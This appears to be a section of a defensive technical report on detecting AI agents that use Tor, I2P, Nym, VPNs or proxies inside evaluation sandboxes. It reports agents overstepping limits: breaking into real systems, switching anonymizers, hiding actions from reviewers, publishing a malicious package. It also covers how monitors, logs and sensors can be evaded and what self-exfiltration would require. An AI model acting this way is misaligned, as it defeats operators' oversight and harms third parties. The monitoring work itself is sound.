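The sandbox operator also controls the machine. However a transport disguises the traffic, the Tor client and the transport's program have to run somewhere, and in a sandbox they leave traces in processes, files and commands. A censor monitoring a home connection cannot see these traces.

An operator that controls the machine can also intercept its traffic by installing its own certificate in the sandbox image, so that ordinary programs accept an intercepting proxy. A government would have to persuade or force millions of people to install one. Because meek and WebTunnel use real HTTPS on the outside, the proxy can try to decrypt it. If the transport's program accepts the operator's certificate, the proxy can read the request inside, including the second server name that meek hides from the gateway; otherwise, the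 connection fails. An obfs4 connection sends the proxy random bytes instead of TLS, and Snowflake's DTLS traffic runs over UDP, which many web proxies don't carry. These results are inferred from how the transports work, so an operator should test them on its own proxy before relying on them.

### Sandboxes with open internet access

The operator's advantage shrinks when the agent's task needs the open internet. In a sandbox as open as AISI's, HTTPS connections to unfamiliar websites are normal, and a WebTunnel connection looks like one of them. A long UDP connection to a stranger's address may also be part of the task. Excluding known sources of false alarms also helps less, because these agents keep connecting to new servers.

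Cloud services cause the most difficulty. Package mirrors, documentation sites and the agent's own tools often use the same few CDNs, and an agent that builds software for Amazon's cloud may have good reason to use the message queue through which Snowflake can reach its broker. Blocking these services would stop much of the agent's work, so the operator has the same problem with meek that a national censor does.

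A wrongful block can also do damage that the operator doesn't notice. In an evaluation, an agent whose download fails halfway may fail the task, and an operator who sees only the score would underestimate the model. Blocking 0.6 percent of innocent connections, the rate that Wu and colleagues estimated for China's rules, would stop about six of the 1,000 connections that a long run might make.

The operator of an open sandbox can still look inside the machine if it has a sensor that monitors the agent's processes and that the agent can't tamper with. Without such a sensor or HTTPS interception, the operator knows little more than an internet provider would, and the transports may hide an agent's use of Tor about as well as they hide a citizen's.

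## Other anonymity networks and the services mistaken for them

An agent with open internet access can use anonymity networks other than Tor, such as I2P and Nym. It can also use a commercial VPN or proxy, which hides the sandbox's IP address from websites but is not an anonymity network.

A service is an anonymity network only if at least two independent parties would have to pool their records to link the source of traffic to its destination. Tor meets this test because making the link would take at least two parties, such as the operators of the guard and the exit. A VPN does not, because the company that runs it knows both its customer's address and the sites the customer visits.

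Whether one operator can link an agent to its destination depends on who runs the servers, not on how many there are. A VPN company that passes traffic through three of its own machines can still make the link alone. If the agent reaches one company's VPN through another company's, neither company can make the link by itself. The test therefore applies to the path the agent actually uses, whatever the product is called.

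### I2P

More than 95 percent of I2P users forward traffic for others, according to the developers' threat model, and the network has no separate class of relays. Each user runs a program called a router, which builds one-way paths, called tunnels, through other users' machines. The sender picks an outbound tunnel, the recipient picks an inbound one, and the message goes through both. The developers recommend three hops per tunnel, but several applications use two. Routers build new tunnels every ten minutes.

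No single machine on the path can identify both ends. The first one receives the sandbox's address but can't determine whether the message started there or the sandbox is forwarding it for somebody else. The developers acknowledge that an attacker at both ends may still be able to link them, as with Tor.

Most I2P traffic stays inside the network. To reach an ordinary website through I2P, an agent needs an outproxy, a server that connects the network to the rest of the internet. StormyCloud, which runs one, says its outproxy handles thousands of requests per second. The outproxy's operator can see which website the agent visits, but not the sandbox's address.

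#### Collecting a list of peers

Each I2P router publishes a signed record of its own contact addresses, and about 6 percent of routers store these records and pass them on, according to I2P's *The Network Database*. I2P has no equivalent of Tor's consensus, but an operator can collect addresses by running its own I2P routers outside the sandboxes. *An Empirical Study of the I2P Anonymity Network and its Censorship Resistance* (2018) counted about 32,000 active peers a day. Ten routers were enough to collect 95 percent of the peer addresses, according to the Circumvention Corpus. The network may have changed a lot since then.

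Detection requires far less than 95 percent. Suppose the operator's list contains half of all peers and a router in the sandbox contacts 20 peers at random. The chance that none of them is on the list is

$$0.5^{20} \approx 0.000001$$

or about one in a million. A single match, however, means little. The 2018 study found 14,000 of the peers behind firewalls or address translation, which suggests that many were home connections, and home addresses often change hands. It also means that a sandbox that refuses incoming connections can still take part in I2P.

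I2P is easiest to spot when it first starts. According to I2P's *About Reseed Hosts*, a new router downloads a bundle of 75 to 100 peer records over HTTPS from one of a few "reseed" hosts listed in the software. A router in a disposable sandbox would normally do this in every run, leaving the host's name in the DNS log and the TLS handshake. Matching names is safer than matching IP addresses, because a reseed host can sit behind Cloudflare, a large CDN. But a router can also start from a file of saved records, so a log without a reseed host doesn't rule I2P out.

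#### I2P in a flow log

After the first start, a flow log shows connections to many unrelated addresses on random ports, over both TCP and UDP. The handshake has no fixed readable bytes, so a network monitor will probably label the connections an unknown protocol, as it would obfs4. An analyst could easily mistake the pattern for file sharing.

Byte counts are also a less reliable measure of what the agent sent than they are with Tor. By default, an I2P router offers to relay 12 to 48 kilobytes a second of other people's traffic, or up to about four gigabytes a day in each direction, though a new router probably relays much less. An operator that sees two gigabytes leave through I2P therefore can't assume that the agent sent them.

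*Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks*, the most relevant recent study, used a dataset of 184,548 flows recorded on experimental networks and published in 2025. Its best classifier missed 14 of 4,592 I2P flows and wrongly flagged 2 of 32,318 ordinary ones. At that false-alarm rate, a million flows containing ten I2P flows would produce about 62 false alerts, so roughly 1 alert in 7 would be real. Flow duration was the most useful feature for classification.

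That is much better than the Tor example with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, but two errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A classifier with twice the rate would make two errors or fewer about a quarter of the time. The researchers also split the flows at random, so the training and test data came from the same networks. Their workload estimate is unreliable too. They expect 6 to 8 alerts an hour on a network with a million flows a day, of which 1 to 2 percent are I2P, but even 1 percent would be 10,000 flows a day, or more than 400 true alerts an hour.

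A second classifier in the study sorts I2P traffic into "exfiltration" and "legitimate" with 91 percent accuracy. The exfiltration class includes all file transfers and peer-to-peer sharing, while the legitimate class includes only web browsing. The classifier can therefore separate bulk transfers from browsing, but it can't distinguish a stolen file from a public dataset.

### Nym and other mixnets

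Mixnets are designed to stop an observer from matching the two ends of a path by timing, an attack Tor does not prevent. Their relays hold each packet for a random time, so packets leave in a different order than they arrived.

Nym, a mixnet in public use, sends each packet through an entry gateway, three layers of mixing relays and an exit gateway. According to *Hidden Services Protocol for Mixnets* (Constantinides, Rahimi and Nonis, 2026), each mixing relay currently delays a packet by 50 milliseconds on average, so the three add about 150 milliseconds. Packets have a fixed size and take independent routes, even when they belong to the same message.

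Nym clients also send cover traffic, which consists of dummy packets that travel through the network and return to the sender. A client sends a packet every 20 milliseconds on average, using a dummy when it has no real data, plus a further dummy every 200 milliseconds. That makes 55 packets a second. With a payload of 2 KiB (2,048 bytes) each, the upload comes to

$$55 \times 2{,}048 \times 3{,}600 \approx 405 \text{ million bytes an hour}$$

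An idle Tor connection sends about 200 kilobytes an hour, so an idle Nym client at these settings sends about 2,000 times as much. The Nym traffic should appear in a flow log as a long connection to one address, with a steady flow in both directions day and night. Its volume gives an upper limit on what the agent could have sent, but not the actual amount.

The entry gateway has the sandbox's address, and a later relay has the packet's destination, so Nym passes the test. Its resistance to an observer who can watch the whole network is less certain. According to *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026), a paper on mixnet delays, Nym's delays are probably too short to stop the most complex attacks. Constantinides and colleagues also found that someone who exchanges messages with a Nym user and runs a single mixing relay can discover the user's entry gateway. Because users keep the same gateway for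 a long time, the attacker can then concentrate on that one machine. A sandbox operator gains nothing from this attack, since the operator's flow log already contains the gateway's address.

A Nym client chooses each packet's whole route in advance, so it needs the relays' addresses. An operator should be able to get the same list by running the client, and can record its traffic at the same time. The operator will have to do its own testing, because Wang and colleagues, Xue and colleagues and the I2P researchers all left Nym out of their experiments. Any rule should also allow for changes in packet size, because Nym's developers have a good reason to change it. Constantinides and colleagues found that web pages loaded about five times faster when the payload was raised from 2 to 10 KiB.

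### Lokinet and its successor

Lokinet is still active, but its developers are replacing it. Like Tor, it uses onion routing, passing traffic through several servers, none of which has the full path. Unlike Tor, which carries only TCP, it carries any internet traffic, including UDP, according to Oxen's *Lokinet*. Its latest release was in July 2025, according to GitPedia's *Lokinet*.

In October 2025, the developers released Session Router, which rewrites most of Lokinet on top of QUIC. According to Session's release notes, it ran alongside Lokinet at first because it lacked some features, including exits to the ordinary internet. An agent could use that version to reach services inside the network but not ordinary sites such as GitHub. Development then nearly stopped for lack of money. In June 2026, the Session Technology Foundation's *The Future of Session* (2026) announced that two or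 three developers would continue the work, down from more than twelve.

Lokinet passes the test only while its servers have independent owners, who register them on a blockchain and put up a cryptocurrency deposit. In *Practical Attacks on Session Messenger and Oxen Blockchain*, Yu and Haines (2026) found flaws in the blockchain that could let an attacker take over the network, which would undermine that independence.

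There is little evidence on how to detect Lokinet. According to Oxen, servers running Session Router use UDP port 1190 by default, so long UDP connections to that port are worth checking, though a server's owner could choose another port. The servers are publicly registered, but their IP addresses may not be public. As with Nym, the practical way to learn which addresses a client contacts is to run one.

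### VPNs and proxies

A commercial VPN encrypts the sandbox's traffic and sends it to the provider's server, which forwards it to the destination. The destination receives the traffic from the provider's address, and the sandbox operator sees one connection to the provider. The provider can see the sandbox's address and every destination. Operators can recognize VPN traffic using commercial lists of VPN servers or the opening messages of common VPN protocols. The first message of a WireGuard connection, for example, is always 148 bytes long. Providers can disguise these messages, much as pluggable transports disguise Tor traffic.

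Some research on VPNs is of limited use for finding them in sandbox traffic. *DecETT* (2025) covers how to recognize which app is running inside an encrypted tunnel such as OpenVPN, which helps only once the operator has found the tunnel. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of how VPNs affect internet measurements, cites two detection methods. CalcuLatency looks for proxies by comparing network delays, and SNITCH looks for VPNs using the apparent location of an IP address. Both work from the server's side of the connection, so GitHub could use them on its visitors, but they wouldn't help a sandbox operator much.

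An open SOCKS proxy is a server that forwards connections for anyone who asks. It hides the sandbox's address from the website but hides very little from the sandbox's operator. SOCKS doesn't encrypt anything, so the request naming the destination crosses the gateway in readable form. The TLS handshake with the website is also readable and usually includes the site's name. A flow log shows only the proxy's address, but an operator with a packet sensor can often read the destination unless the agent's connection to the proxy is itself encrypted.

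#### Residential proxies

Residential proxy companies sell access to home internet connections. A customer's traffic reaches websites from a household's address, which they are less likely to block than a data center's or a Tor exit's. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) notes that scraping bots use these services to get past bot defenses. Some of the connections belong to people whose phones are infected with proxy malware.

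Most of these companies route the customer's traffic through their own network before sending it out through a home connection. The path may therefore have several hops, like Tor's, but one company controls it and can link the two ends. The sandbox operator sees a connection to the company's entry server, so it needs the names and addresses of those servers. A list of residential addresses would be no more useful to it than a list of Tor exits.

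#### Tunnelling services

Public tunnelling services work in the opposite direction, letting outsiders reach a program in the sandbox through a public address. Visitors see the service's address, not the sandbox's, but the provider sees both. Developers use these services to show colleagues unfinished software, so an agent may have an ordinary reason to open a tunnel. The usual sign is a long-lived outbound connection to the provider, often with its domain name in the DNS log or TLS handshake.

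Few published tests measure how well an operator can detect open SOCKS proxies or tunnelling services from inside a network. The clues above are inferred from how these services work, so an operator should test them on its own traffic.

| System | Who can link source and destination | What the sandbox's flow log shows | Where to get addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | No single relay | One or a few long TCP connections | The consensus, except for bridges |
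| I2P | No single peer | Many peers, random ports, TCP and UDP | Running I2P routers |
| Nym | No single node | One address, steady traffic even when idle | Probably from the client |
| Lokinet, Session Router | No single server | Probably long UDP connections | Probably from the client |
| Commercial VPN | The VPN company | One server, often over UDP | Commercial lists |
| Open SOCKS proxy | The proxy's owner | The proxy's address | Incomplete public lists |
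| Residential proxy | The proxy company | The company's entry server | The company's domains |
| Tunnelling service | The tunnelling company | A long connection to the company | The company's domains |

### One service inside another

When an agent connects to a VPN and then to Tor, the operator sees only the VPN connection. The VPN company sees the addresses of the sandbox and the Tor guard, the guard sees the VPN's address, and the exit sees the website. No single party can connect the sandbox to the website, so the path is still an anonymity network. Tor's idle padding might be visible as a pattern of small packets inside the VPN tunnel, but many VPNs also send small packets at regular intervals, so the sandbox's process log is a better place to check for Tor.

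When traffic goes through Tor first and then a VPN, the operator's Tor alert works as usual because the first connection goes to a guard. The traffic reaches the website from the VPN's address, so the website can't identify it with a list of Tor exits. An agent might choose this order if a website blocks Tor.

An agent can also reach Tor through I2P. StormyCloud's outproxy connects to .onion addresses, so an agent could visit a Tor onion service while its sandbox contacts only I2P peers. Reaching I2P through Tor is harder because I2P's developers have blocked connections to their network over Tor since 2024.

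A detector therefore identifies the outermost layer. A VPN alert is correct about the VPN but doesn't rule out Tor running inside it.

### An agent that switches from Tor to a proxy

According to one press account, AISI's agent switched from Tor to another proxy in July 2026 while signing up for GitHub. If another agent did the same with a plain SOCKS proxy, its first attempt would connect to a Tor guard relay and trigger the Tor alert. Its second attempt to open the same account would connect to an address that is on no Tor list, and would not trigger the alert.

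The agent has lost much of its anonymity by the linking test, because the proxy's owner can now connect the sandbox to GitHub. This hardly matters if the agent only needs its requests to reach GitHub from a different address. An operator relying on the Tor alert might conclude that the behavior had stopped, when the agent had switched to a method that worked better.

The operator could still catch the second attempt, because a packet sensor would recognize the SOCKS request and could read GitHub's name in it. In a sandbox with open access, the agent could have reached GitHub directly, so any indirect route is worth investigating. Some will be harmless, for example when the task is to test a website from several countries.

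### What the alert should name

An alert labelled only "anonymizer detected" is too coarse, because the operator's next step depends on which system is in use. With a VPN or residential proxy, the operator can ask the provider for records that might identify the destination, but Tor has no single provider to ask. With SOCKS, the destination may already be in the operator's packet capture. With I2P, some of the outgoing data may belong to other I2P users. With a tunnelling service, the operator needs to quickly check what outsiders can reach inside the sandbox.

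The alert should therefore name the specific system and the evidence for it, such as "Tor: address and port match a listed guard" or "SOCKS proxy: request for github.com". A traffic classifier's label deserves less confidence than either of these. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* cites work by Al-Naami and colleagues that sorted traffic into Tor, I2P, VPN and ordinary connections with 94 percent accuracy, which can still produce many wrong labels on a busy network. If the operator knows only that some server is forwarding the traffic, the alert should use the label "unidentified proxy".

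When alerts have specific names, an agent that switches from Tor to a proxy triggers two different kinds of alert, and different people may handle them. The operator can avoid this by grouping each run's alerts under a broader heading, such as "indirect connection", so that an analyst who opens the Tor alert also sees the switch to a proxy.

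## Evidence of anonymity software inside the sandbox

An operator with an "unidentified proxy" alert can often identify the proxy by looking inside the sandbox. To use Tor, for example, the agent has to get a client onto the disk, start it and configure other programs to use it. Each step can leave a record on the machine, even when a pluggable transport disguises the traffic.

A record of a file sent out through Tor proves much more than an unused Tor package on the disk, so it helps to give each run one of four grades.

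| Grade | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | The client's files are on the disk | A package log, or a new file whose hash matches a Tor release |
| Started | The client has run | A process record |
| Connected | The client has reached the Tor network | A connection from that process to a relay, or a freshly downloaded consensus |
| Used to carry data | Another program has sent or received something through the client | A connection from that program to the client's local port, with matching traffic to the guard |

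The grades describe what happened on the machine, so a run can reach the fourth and highest grade even if the agent achieves nothing. The Hacker News reports that in the July incident, the agent reached GitHub's CAPTCHA over Tor and failed it. The CAPTCHA must have come back through a Tor circuit, so that run belongs in the fourth grade.

A run can also reach the third grade almost by accident. On an ordinary Debian or Ubuntu virtual machine, installing the Tor package also starts Tor as a background service, which connects to the Tor network even if the agent never uses it. This usually doesn't happen in a container, because most container images don't run a service manager.

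### From the download to the first connection

The earliest trace is usually a download. If the agent installs Tor from its Linux distribution, the package manager logs the name, version and time. If the agent downloads the program from the Tor Project's website, the site's name normally appears in the DNS log or the TLS handshake. File-integrity monitoring covers both cases by storing a hash of every file in the sandbox image and reporting new or changed files. The operator can then compare the new hashes with those of published Tor releases. A match identifies the program even if the file was renamed, but a copy the agent compiled itself will not match any release.

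A common harmless reason for Tor to be in a sandbox is that another program depends on it. For example, OnionShare, a file-sharing program, needs Tor, so installing OnionShare also installs Tor. An agent that installs a large bundle of security tools may not know that the bundle includes Tor.

The next sign is a new process, which two kinds of collector can record. The Linux audit system, part of the kernel, logs chosen system calls, which are requests that programs make to the kernel, such as to start another program or open a connection. An eBPF sensor, such as the open-source Falco or Tetragon, uses small programs that the operator loads into the kernel and that run whenever a chosen event occurs. Either kind can record the program's path, its arguments and its parent, the process that started it. If the parent is the service manager, Tor probably started on its own after installation.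 If it is the agent's shell, the agent probably ran the command. Some ordinary software also starts a Tor client. The Brave browser, for example, does so when a user opens a private window with Tor.

These collectors can run on the host for most containers, but gVisor, a container system from Google, handles most of a container's system calls in a separate program instead of passing them to the host's kernel. A collector on the host may then miss every process the agent starts, so the operator has to use gVisor's own monitoring.

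A running Tor client listens for other programs on a local port, which is 9050 by default, or 9150 for the client that comes with Tor Browser. Traffic to this port uses the internal loopback interface and bypasses the virtual network card, so a packet sensor at the gateway can't see it. The audit system or an eBPF sensor can record the system call that opens the port, and a regular listing of open ports will also find it. The operator needs to know which process holds the port, because the number alone is weak evidence. For example, the monitoring system Prometheus has a component for watching memcached servers that also uses 9150 by default.

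The client's settings are in a file called torrc. Its data directory, commonly /var/lib/tor on a Linux server, contains a cached consensus and a file called state that lists its guards. File-integrity monitoring reports these files when they appear, if the operator has configured it to watch their directories.

The cached consensus is the most useful of these files because it records the hour at which it became valid. If that hour is later than the start of the sandbox, the client almost certainly reached the network during this run. An older copy may be left over from the image build. The state file lists guards that the operator can compare with the flow log, but its dates are unreliable for a timeline because Tor deliberately shifts them by a random amount. A torrc file on its own shows very little, since many public code repositories contain one and the agent may have cloned such a repository.

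These files can also provide details that the network methods miss. If the agent configured a bridge, torrc normally contains the bridge's address and the transport's name. If the client hosted an onion service, the service's directory contains its private key and a file with its .onion address. The operator can then work out what outsiders could reach.

### Sending other programs through the client

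A running client carries none of the agent's traffic until a program connects to its local port. The agent can direct a program there with a command-line option, an environment variable such as ALL_PROXY, or a wrapper such as torsocks, which loads a library into the program to intercept its network calls. The audit system's usual record of a command includes the options but not the environment variables, so a rule that searches only arguments will miss the second method. A sensor that records connections detects all three, because each makes the program connect to 127.0.0.1 (the machine's own address) on the client's port.

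That local connection is the best single sign that a run has reached the fourth grade. But many companies set the same environment variables for their own proxies, so the operator should confirm that the process listening on the port is a Tor client.

Redirection can also fail without the agent noticing. torsocks works only with programs that load shared libraries, so a statically linked program bypasses it. The command then includes torsocks, but the flow log shows a direct connection to the website, even if the Tor client is connected.

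Another kind of failure leaves a .onion name in the DNS log. Current onion addresses have 56 characters before the suffix, and the query shows the operator exactly which service a program tried to reach, which the flow log never does. The query doesn't prove that Tor was installed, because a crawler that follows every link on a page or a script that checks suspicious domains from a threat report will look up .onion names even on a machine that has never had Tor. If the operator finds no other evidence, the run gets no grade.

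### Searching what the agent typed

An agent leaves a transcript of its actions, which most intruders don't. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, write a file or fetch a page. The program that runs the agent carries out each request and records it and its result in the transcript. This program often runs outside the sandbox, in which case even an agent with administrator rights inside the sandbox can't edit the transcript.

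A text search of the transcript can therefore detect anonymity software with little effort. Good search terms include torrc, torsocks, torproject.org, .onion and the local port numbers. Searching for "Tor" as a whole word avoids most false matches from words such as "monitor", "directory" and "torch", the package name of a popular machine-learning library.

The location of a match in the transcript also matters. If an agent reads a security article, its results will contain many mentions of Tor even if it never used Tor, so the search should begin with the commands and files that the agent wrote. A matching command shows an attempt, and the output below it often shows how far the attempt got. For example, a Tor client logs "Bootstrapped 100%" when it is ready to carry traffic, so that line supports the third grade.

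#### Two large reviews

After the July incident, AISI searched its older evaluations for similar behavior that had gone unnoticed. According to iTnews, the scan covered around 40,000 transcripts with close to four million messages. That is about 100 messages per transcript, while the 122 runs of the July evaluation averaged more than 1,700. Longer transcripts contain more passing mentions of Tor, so a false-alarm rate measured on short runs will underestimate the rate for long ones.

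Anthropic's review was far larger. It followed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber evaluations that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from evaluations that it thought might have had internet access. It had used an AI agent to search for these transcripts, but the search missed a set from evaluations that also had access. Anthropic found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and discovered the fourth incident in it.

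It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 1.9 percent). In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would take a person about 77 working years at one minute each. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

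It is reassuring that the scan found all four incidents again, but they comprised just seven runs. Anthropic also already knew about them, so the result can't show how many unknown cases the scan would miss. The earlier review missed the fourth incident because nobody had searched the right transcripts, so a better reviewing model would not have helped.

An operator looking for Tor can copy the two stages but should change the search terms. A command that sends a program's traffic through a Tor client contains 127.0.0.1, which isn't a public address. The command usually contains a web address too, but a script can read that address from a file instead. Adding the Tor terms to the first stage adds almost no work.

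#### What the reviewing model reads

The transcript under review can mislead a model in the second stage. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, on the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because its reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

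Removing the reasoning can also make the monitor miss an incident. In another of the incidents, an internal research model eventually noted in its reasoning that it had done harm. Without that reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed the incident, since nothing in the commands or their results triggered it. An operator can run the second stage both with and without the reasoning and review any transcript that either run flags.

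Anthropic's monitor had to judge whether an action was reckless, which depends on whether the target is real. Whether a program connected through Tor is a simpler question of fact, and the reviewing model can be told to cite the line that shows it. This should make the model harder to mislead, although nobody appears to have tested this for Tor. A person can then check the cited line. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and compare their interpretation with the transcript.

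Some models may refuse to analyze attack logs. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 events. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that the safety filters of frontier models blocked the analysis, so the responders switched to GLM 5.2, a model they could run themselves. The paper treats all these details as preliminary. Because safety filters of this kind are designed to detect material like attack commands, an operator should test its reviewing model on an old attack transcript before an incident.

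### One run in three records

In the flow record from the section on relay lists, a sandbox connected to a listed guard. Suppose the operator also has a process log and a transcript of the same run. All the details are invented.

| Time (UTC) | Record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 14:19:31 | Transcript | A command to install the Tor package |
| 14:20:02 | Process | Tor starts as process 812; its parent is the service manager |
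| 14:20:05 | Process | Process 812 connects to 203.0.113.40, port 9001 |
| 14:20:05 | Flow | 10.0.4.17 to 203.0.113.40, port 9001; 1.9 MB out, 6.2 MB in |
| 14:31:40 | Transcript | A command to upload results.tar (1.2 MB) to files.example through 127.0.0.1, port 9050 |
| 14:31:40 | Process | The upload program, process 1044, connects to 127.0.0.1, port 9050 |

Starting from the flow record, the operator checks the scheduler's records to find which run had the address 10.0.4.17 at 14:20. It then searches that run's process log for a connection to the same destination at the same time and finds process 812. If several processes had connected to that relay, the operator would also need the local port number. Many eBPF sensors record it, but the audit system's record of an outgoing connection normally gives only the destination. The sandbox and gateway clocks can differ by a few seconds, so the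 search should allow for that.

The evidence so far puts the run in the third grade, and an unused package could have produced all of it. The connection from process 1044 to port 9050 raises the run to the fourth grade. The parent of that process is the shell that ran the agent's command, so the operator can find the corresponding line in the transcript and the name of the destination.

The byte counts offer a check. The operator starts a fresh Tor client in the same image and leaves it idle for as long as the original connection lasted. Say it sends 0.6 MB and receives 6.1 MB, mostly for the directory. The original connection then sent 1.3 MB that an idle client wouldn't have. In Tor's older cell format, each 536-byte encrypted cell carries at most 498 bytes of a program's data, so uploading the file should take about

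$$1.2 \times \frac{536}{498} \approx 1.3 \text{ MB}$$

The figures agree, so the file probably went out through Tor. The operator needs a copy of the disk to learn what the file contained, and the output of the upload command to learn whether the website accepted it.

From the flow record alone, the operator could conclude that something in the sandbox had very likely connected to Tor. The transcript alone would show the commands the agent requested, but a command can fail or do something other than what its text suggests. Without the transcript, the process log would still be enough to place the run in the fourth grade, and it would also contain the destination if the sensor recorded the upload program's arguments. The process log is the hardest of the three records to replace, and the one an operator is least likely to have when the sandbox is a virtual machine.

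### Where the records fail

Many sandboxes exist for only a few minutes, so collectors that take regular snapshots work poorly. Listing processes every 60 seconds will catch a process that lasts three seconds about one time in 20, and an hourly file check may never run. Collectors that record each event as it happens avoid this problem if they send the records elsewhere before the container disappears. The operator can also copy Tor's data directory, which is a few megabytes, when the run ends.

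Tor can run inside another program, because its developers designed Arti, the newer implementation, to be usable as a library. A sandbox running such a program may have no process called tor, no torrc and no local port. The program still has to connect to a relay, so a process record will show an unfamiliar program connecting to a guard's address. The run therefore reaches the third grade as before. The fourth grade is harder to establish, because there may be no local connection between two programs to observe, in which case the operator has to rely on byte counts. If the agent wrote the program itself, the library's name will normally be in the transcript, either in the source code or in the list of dependencies.

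An agent with administrator rights can edit the logs inside its own virtual machine and stop the sensor that writes them. The reported incidents give mixed evidence on whether agents try to hide what they do. AISI's agent hid its actions on GitHub from the people reading the pull request. Anthropic reports that in its four incidents, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, but an operator shouldn't rely on that. To detect a stopped sensor, the operator can have it send a short message every few seconds and treat any gap as an alert. Some gaps will be innocent, since the audit system can drop records when a busy machine produces them too fast.

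Neither kind of sensor covers other people's machines. The agent in July briefly controlled a stranger's container, and no process log at AISI could have recorded what ran there. If an agent rents a server and runs a Tor client on it, the sandbox's flow log will contain a connection to the server but no traffic that looks like Tor. The transcript is then the only record of the commands.

Transcripts may contain only summaries of the agent's reasoning, as AISI's did at first. This makes it harder to explain why an agent used Tor than to detect that it did, because the transcript still contains the agent's commands. But searching the reasoning for the word "Tor" will probably miss some cases, since a summary can leave it out.

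Monitoring that depends on the agent's reasoning may also get weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on AISI's pre-release tests of models, that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's behavior are weakening. A process record doesn't depend on any of these properties, and a second model that reads only commands and results depends on them less than one that also relies on the agent's account of itself.

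Evidence can also be lost during long runs. A model can take in only so much text at once, so software that runs agents for many hours often replaces the older part of the conversation with a compaction summary, a short description of what the agent has done so far. AISI used such summaries when it re-created the July attack for later experiments, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. If an operator saves only the text available to the model at the end of a run, a Tor installation from the first hour may be reduced to half a sentence or missing entirely. The operator should write each tool call to a separate log as it happens. The operator can also search this log during the evaluation. AISI has since added real-time monitoring to its own evaluations, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous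 capabilities* (2026).

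## What self-exfiltration and replication would require of a network

In the invented run above, an agent sent a 1.2 MB file through Tor. A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, roughly 800,000 times as much. An agent that copied its own model out of its operator's reach would be far more alarming than one that uploaded a results file, but it would need much more from the network. It would also need several things that no network can provide.

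### Escapes, leaks and copies

An agent leaves its sandbox when its code reaches a machine or network that the operator meant to keep from it. It leaks data when it sends out information that should have stayed inside, such as a password. In self-exfiltration, an AI system copies its own weights to a place its operator does not control. In autonomous replication, it starts copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which covers tests of AI models for dangerous abilities, counts a copy as replication only if it includes the weights, the application code and the environment they run in.

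Any of these can happen without the others. A preview version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped its sandbox without transferring any weights (Air, Volkov et al., 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). AISI's agent could have leaked data without escaping, because AISI had left its internet access open. A model that copies its weights to a stranger's server has exfiltrated itself even if nobody ever runs the copy. An agent that starts extra copies of itself on its operator's own cluster has replicated, but the operator can still delete its weights.

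### Reaching the weights

In many systems, the model runs on its developer's servers and the sandbox only carries out the model's commands. The weights never enter the sandbox, so the agent can't copy them. This was the case at AISI in July. Air and colleagues faced the same limit when testing whether Claude and GPT models could replicate. Because models behind an API can't transfer their own weights, the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen, an openly published model, to copy instead.

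To take its own weights, a sandboxed agent would first have to break into the servers that hold them. The upload would then probably start from those servers, so the sandbox's flow log might record only the connections the agent used to control the upload.

An operator that runs an open-weight model itself may keep the weights on the same machine as the sandbox. The agent could copy them from there, but anyone can already download them. Operators with private models have the most to lose if they let agents work close to the weights, as an AI company might when it uses agents for research on its own cluster.

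### Where anonymity would help

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) divides replication into obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying onto it, and persisting there. Providers normally charge for computing power, so renting it and paying for it are separate steps. The effects of Tor in this table are inferred from how Tor works, not from test results.

| Step | What Tor would hide | Likely effect |
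|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | Nothing useful | Unnecessary |
| Transferring them | The destination, from the operator | Helps with secrecy, but slows the transfer and may trigger an alert |
| Renting computers | The agent's address, from the cloud company | Often a hindrance |
| Paying | The address the payment came from | Small help, since the agent still needs money |
| Keeping copies running | Where the copies are | Probably the most help |

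Tor can't help an agent reach servers inside its operator's network, because an exit relay on the public internet has no route to them. It would help during the transfer of the weights by hiding the destination from the operator, who could otherwise ask the hosting company to switch the server off. But an ordinary HTTPS upload to a cloud storage service would be faster, and in a sandbox with open internet access it would also look more routine.

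Tor makes renting a computer harder. A cloud company may want proof of identity, which Tor doesn't provide, and it can treat a sign-up from a listed Tor exit with suspicion, as GitHub reportedly did in July. An agent can avoid renting by breaking into other people's machines, as the agents in Air and colleagues' experiments did.

Once copies are running on new machines, an onion service would let them stay reachable without revealing their locations, so anyone trying to shut them down would first have to find each one. Because the Tor connections start at the new machines, the companies hosting those machines might notice the connections, but the operator of the original sandbox would not.

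### Nine days for a terabyte

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. If *S* is the size in bytes and *r* the speed in bits per second, the transfer takes 8*S*/*r* seconds. At 10 Mbit/s that is

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{7}} = 800{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 9.3 \text{ days}$$

For years, Tor connections were usually slower than 10 Mbit/s. Tor allowed each stream only 500 cells in transit at once, each with about 500 bytes of data. In its proposal to replace this limit, the Tor Project calculated that it held a stream to about 500 kilobytes a second, or 4 Mbit/s, on a circuit with a half-second delay. Onion services were even slower because their paths are longer.

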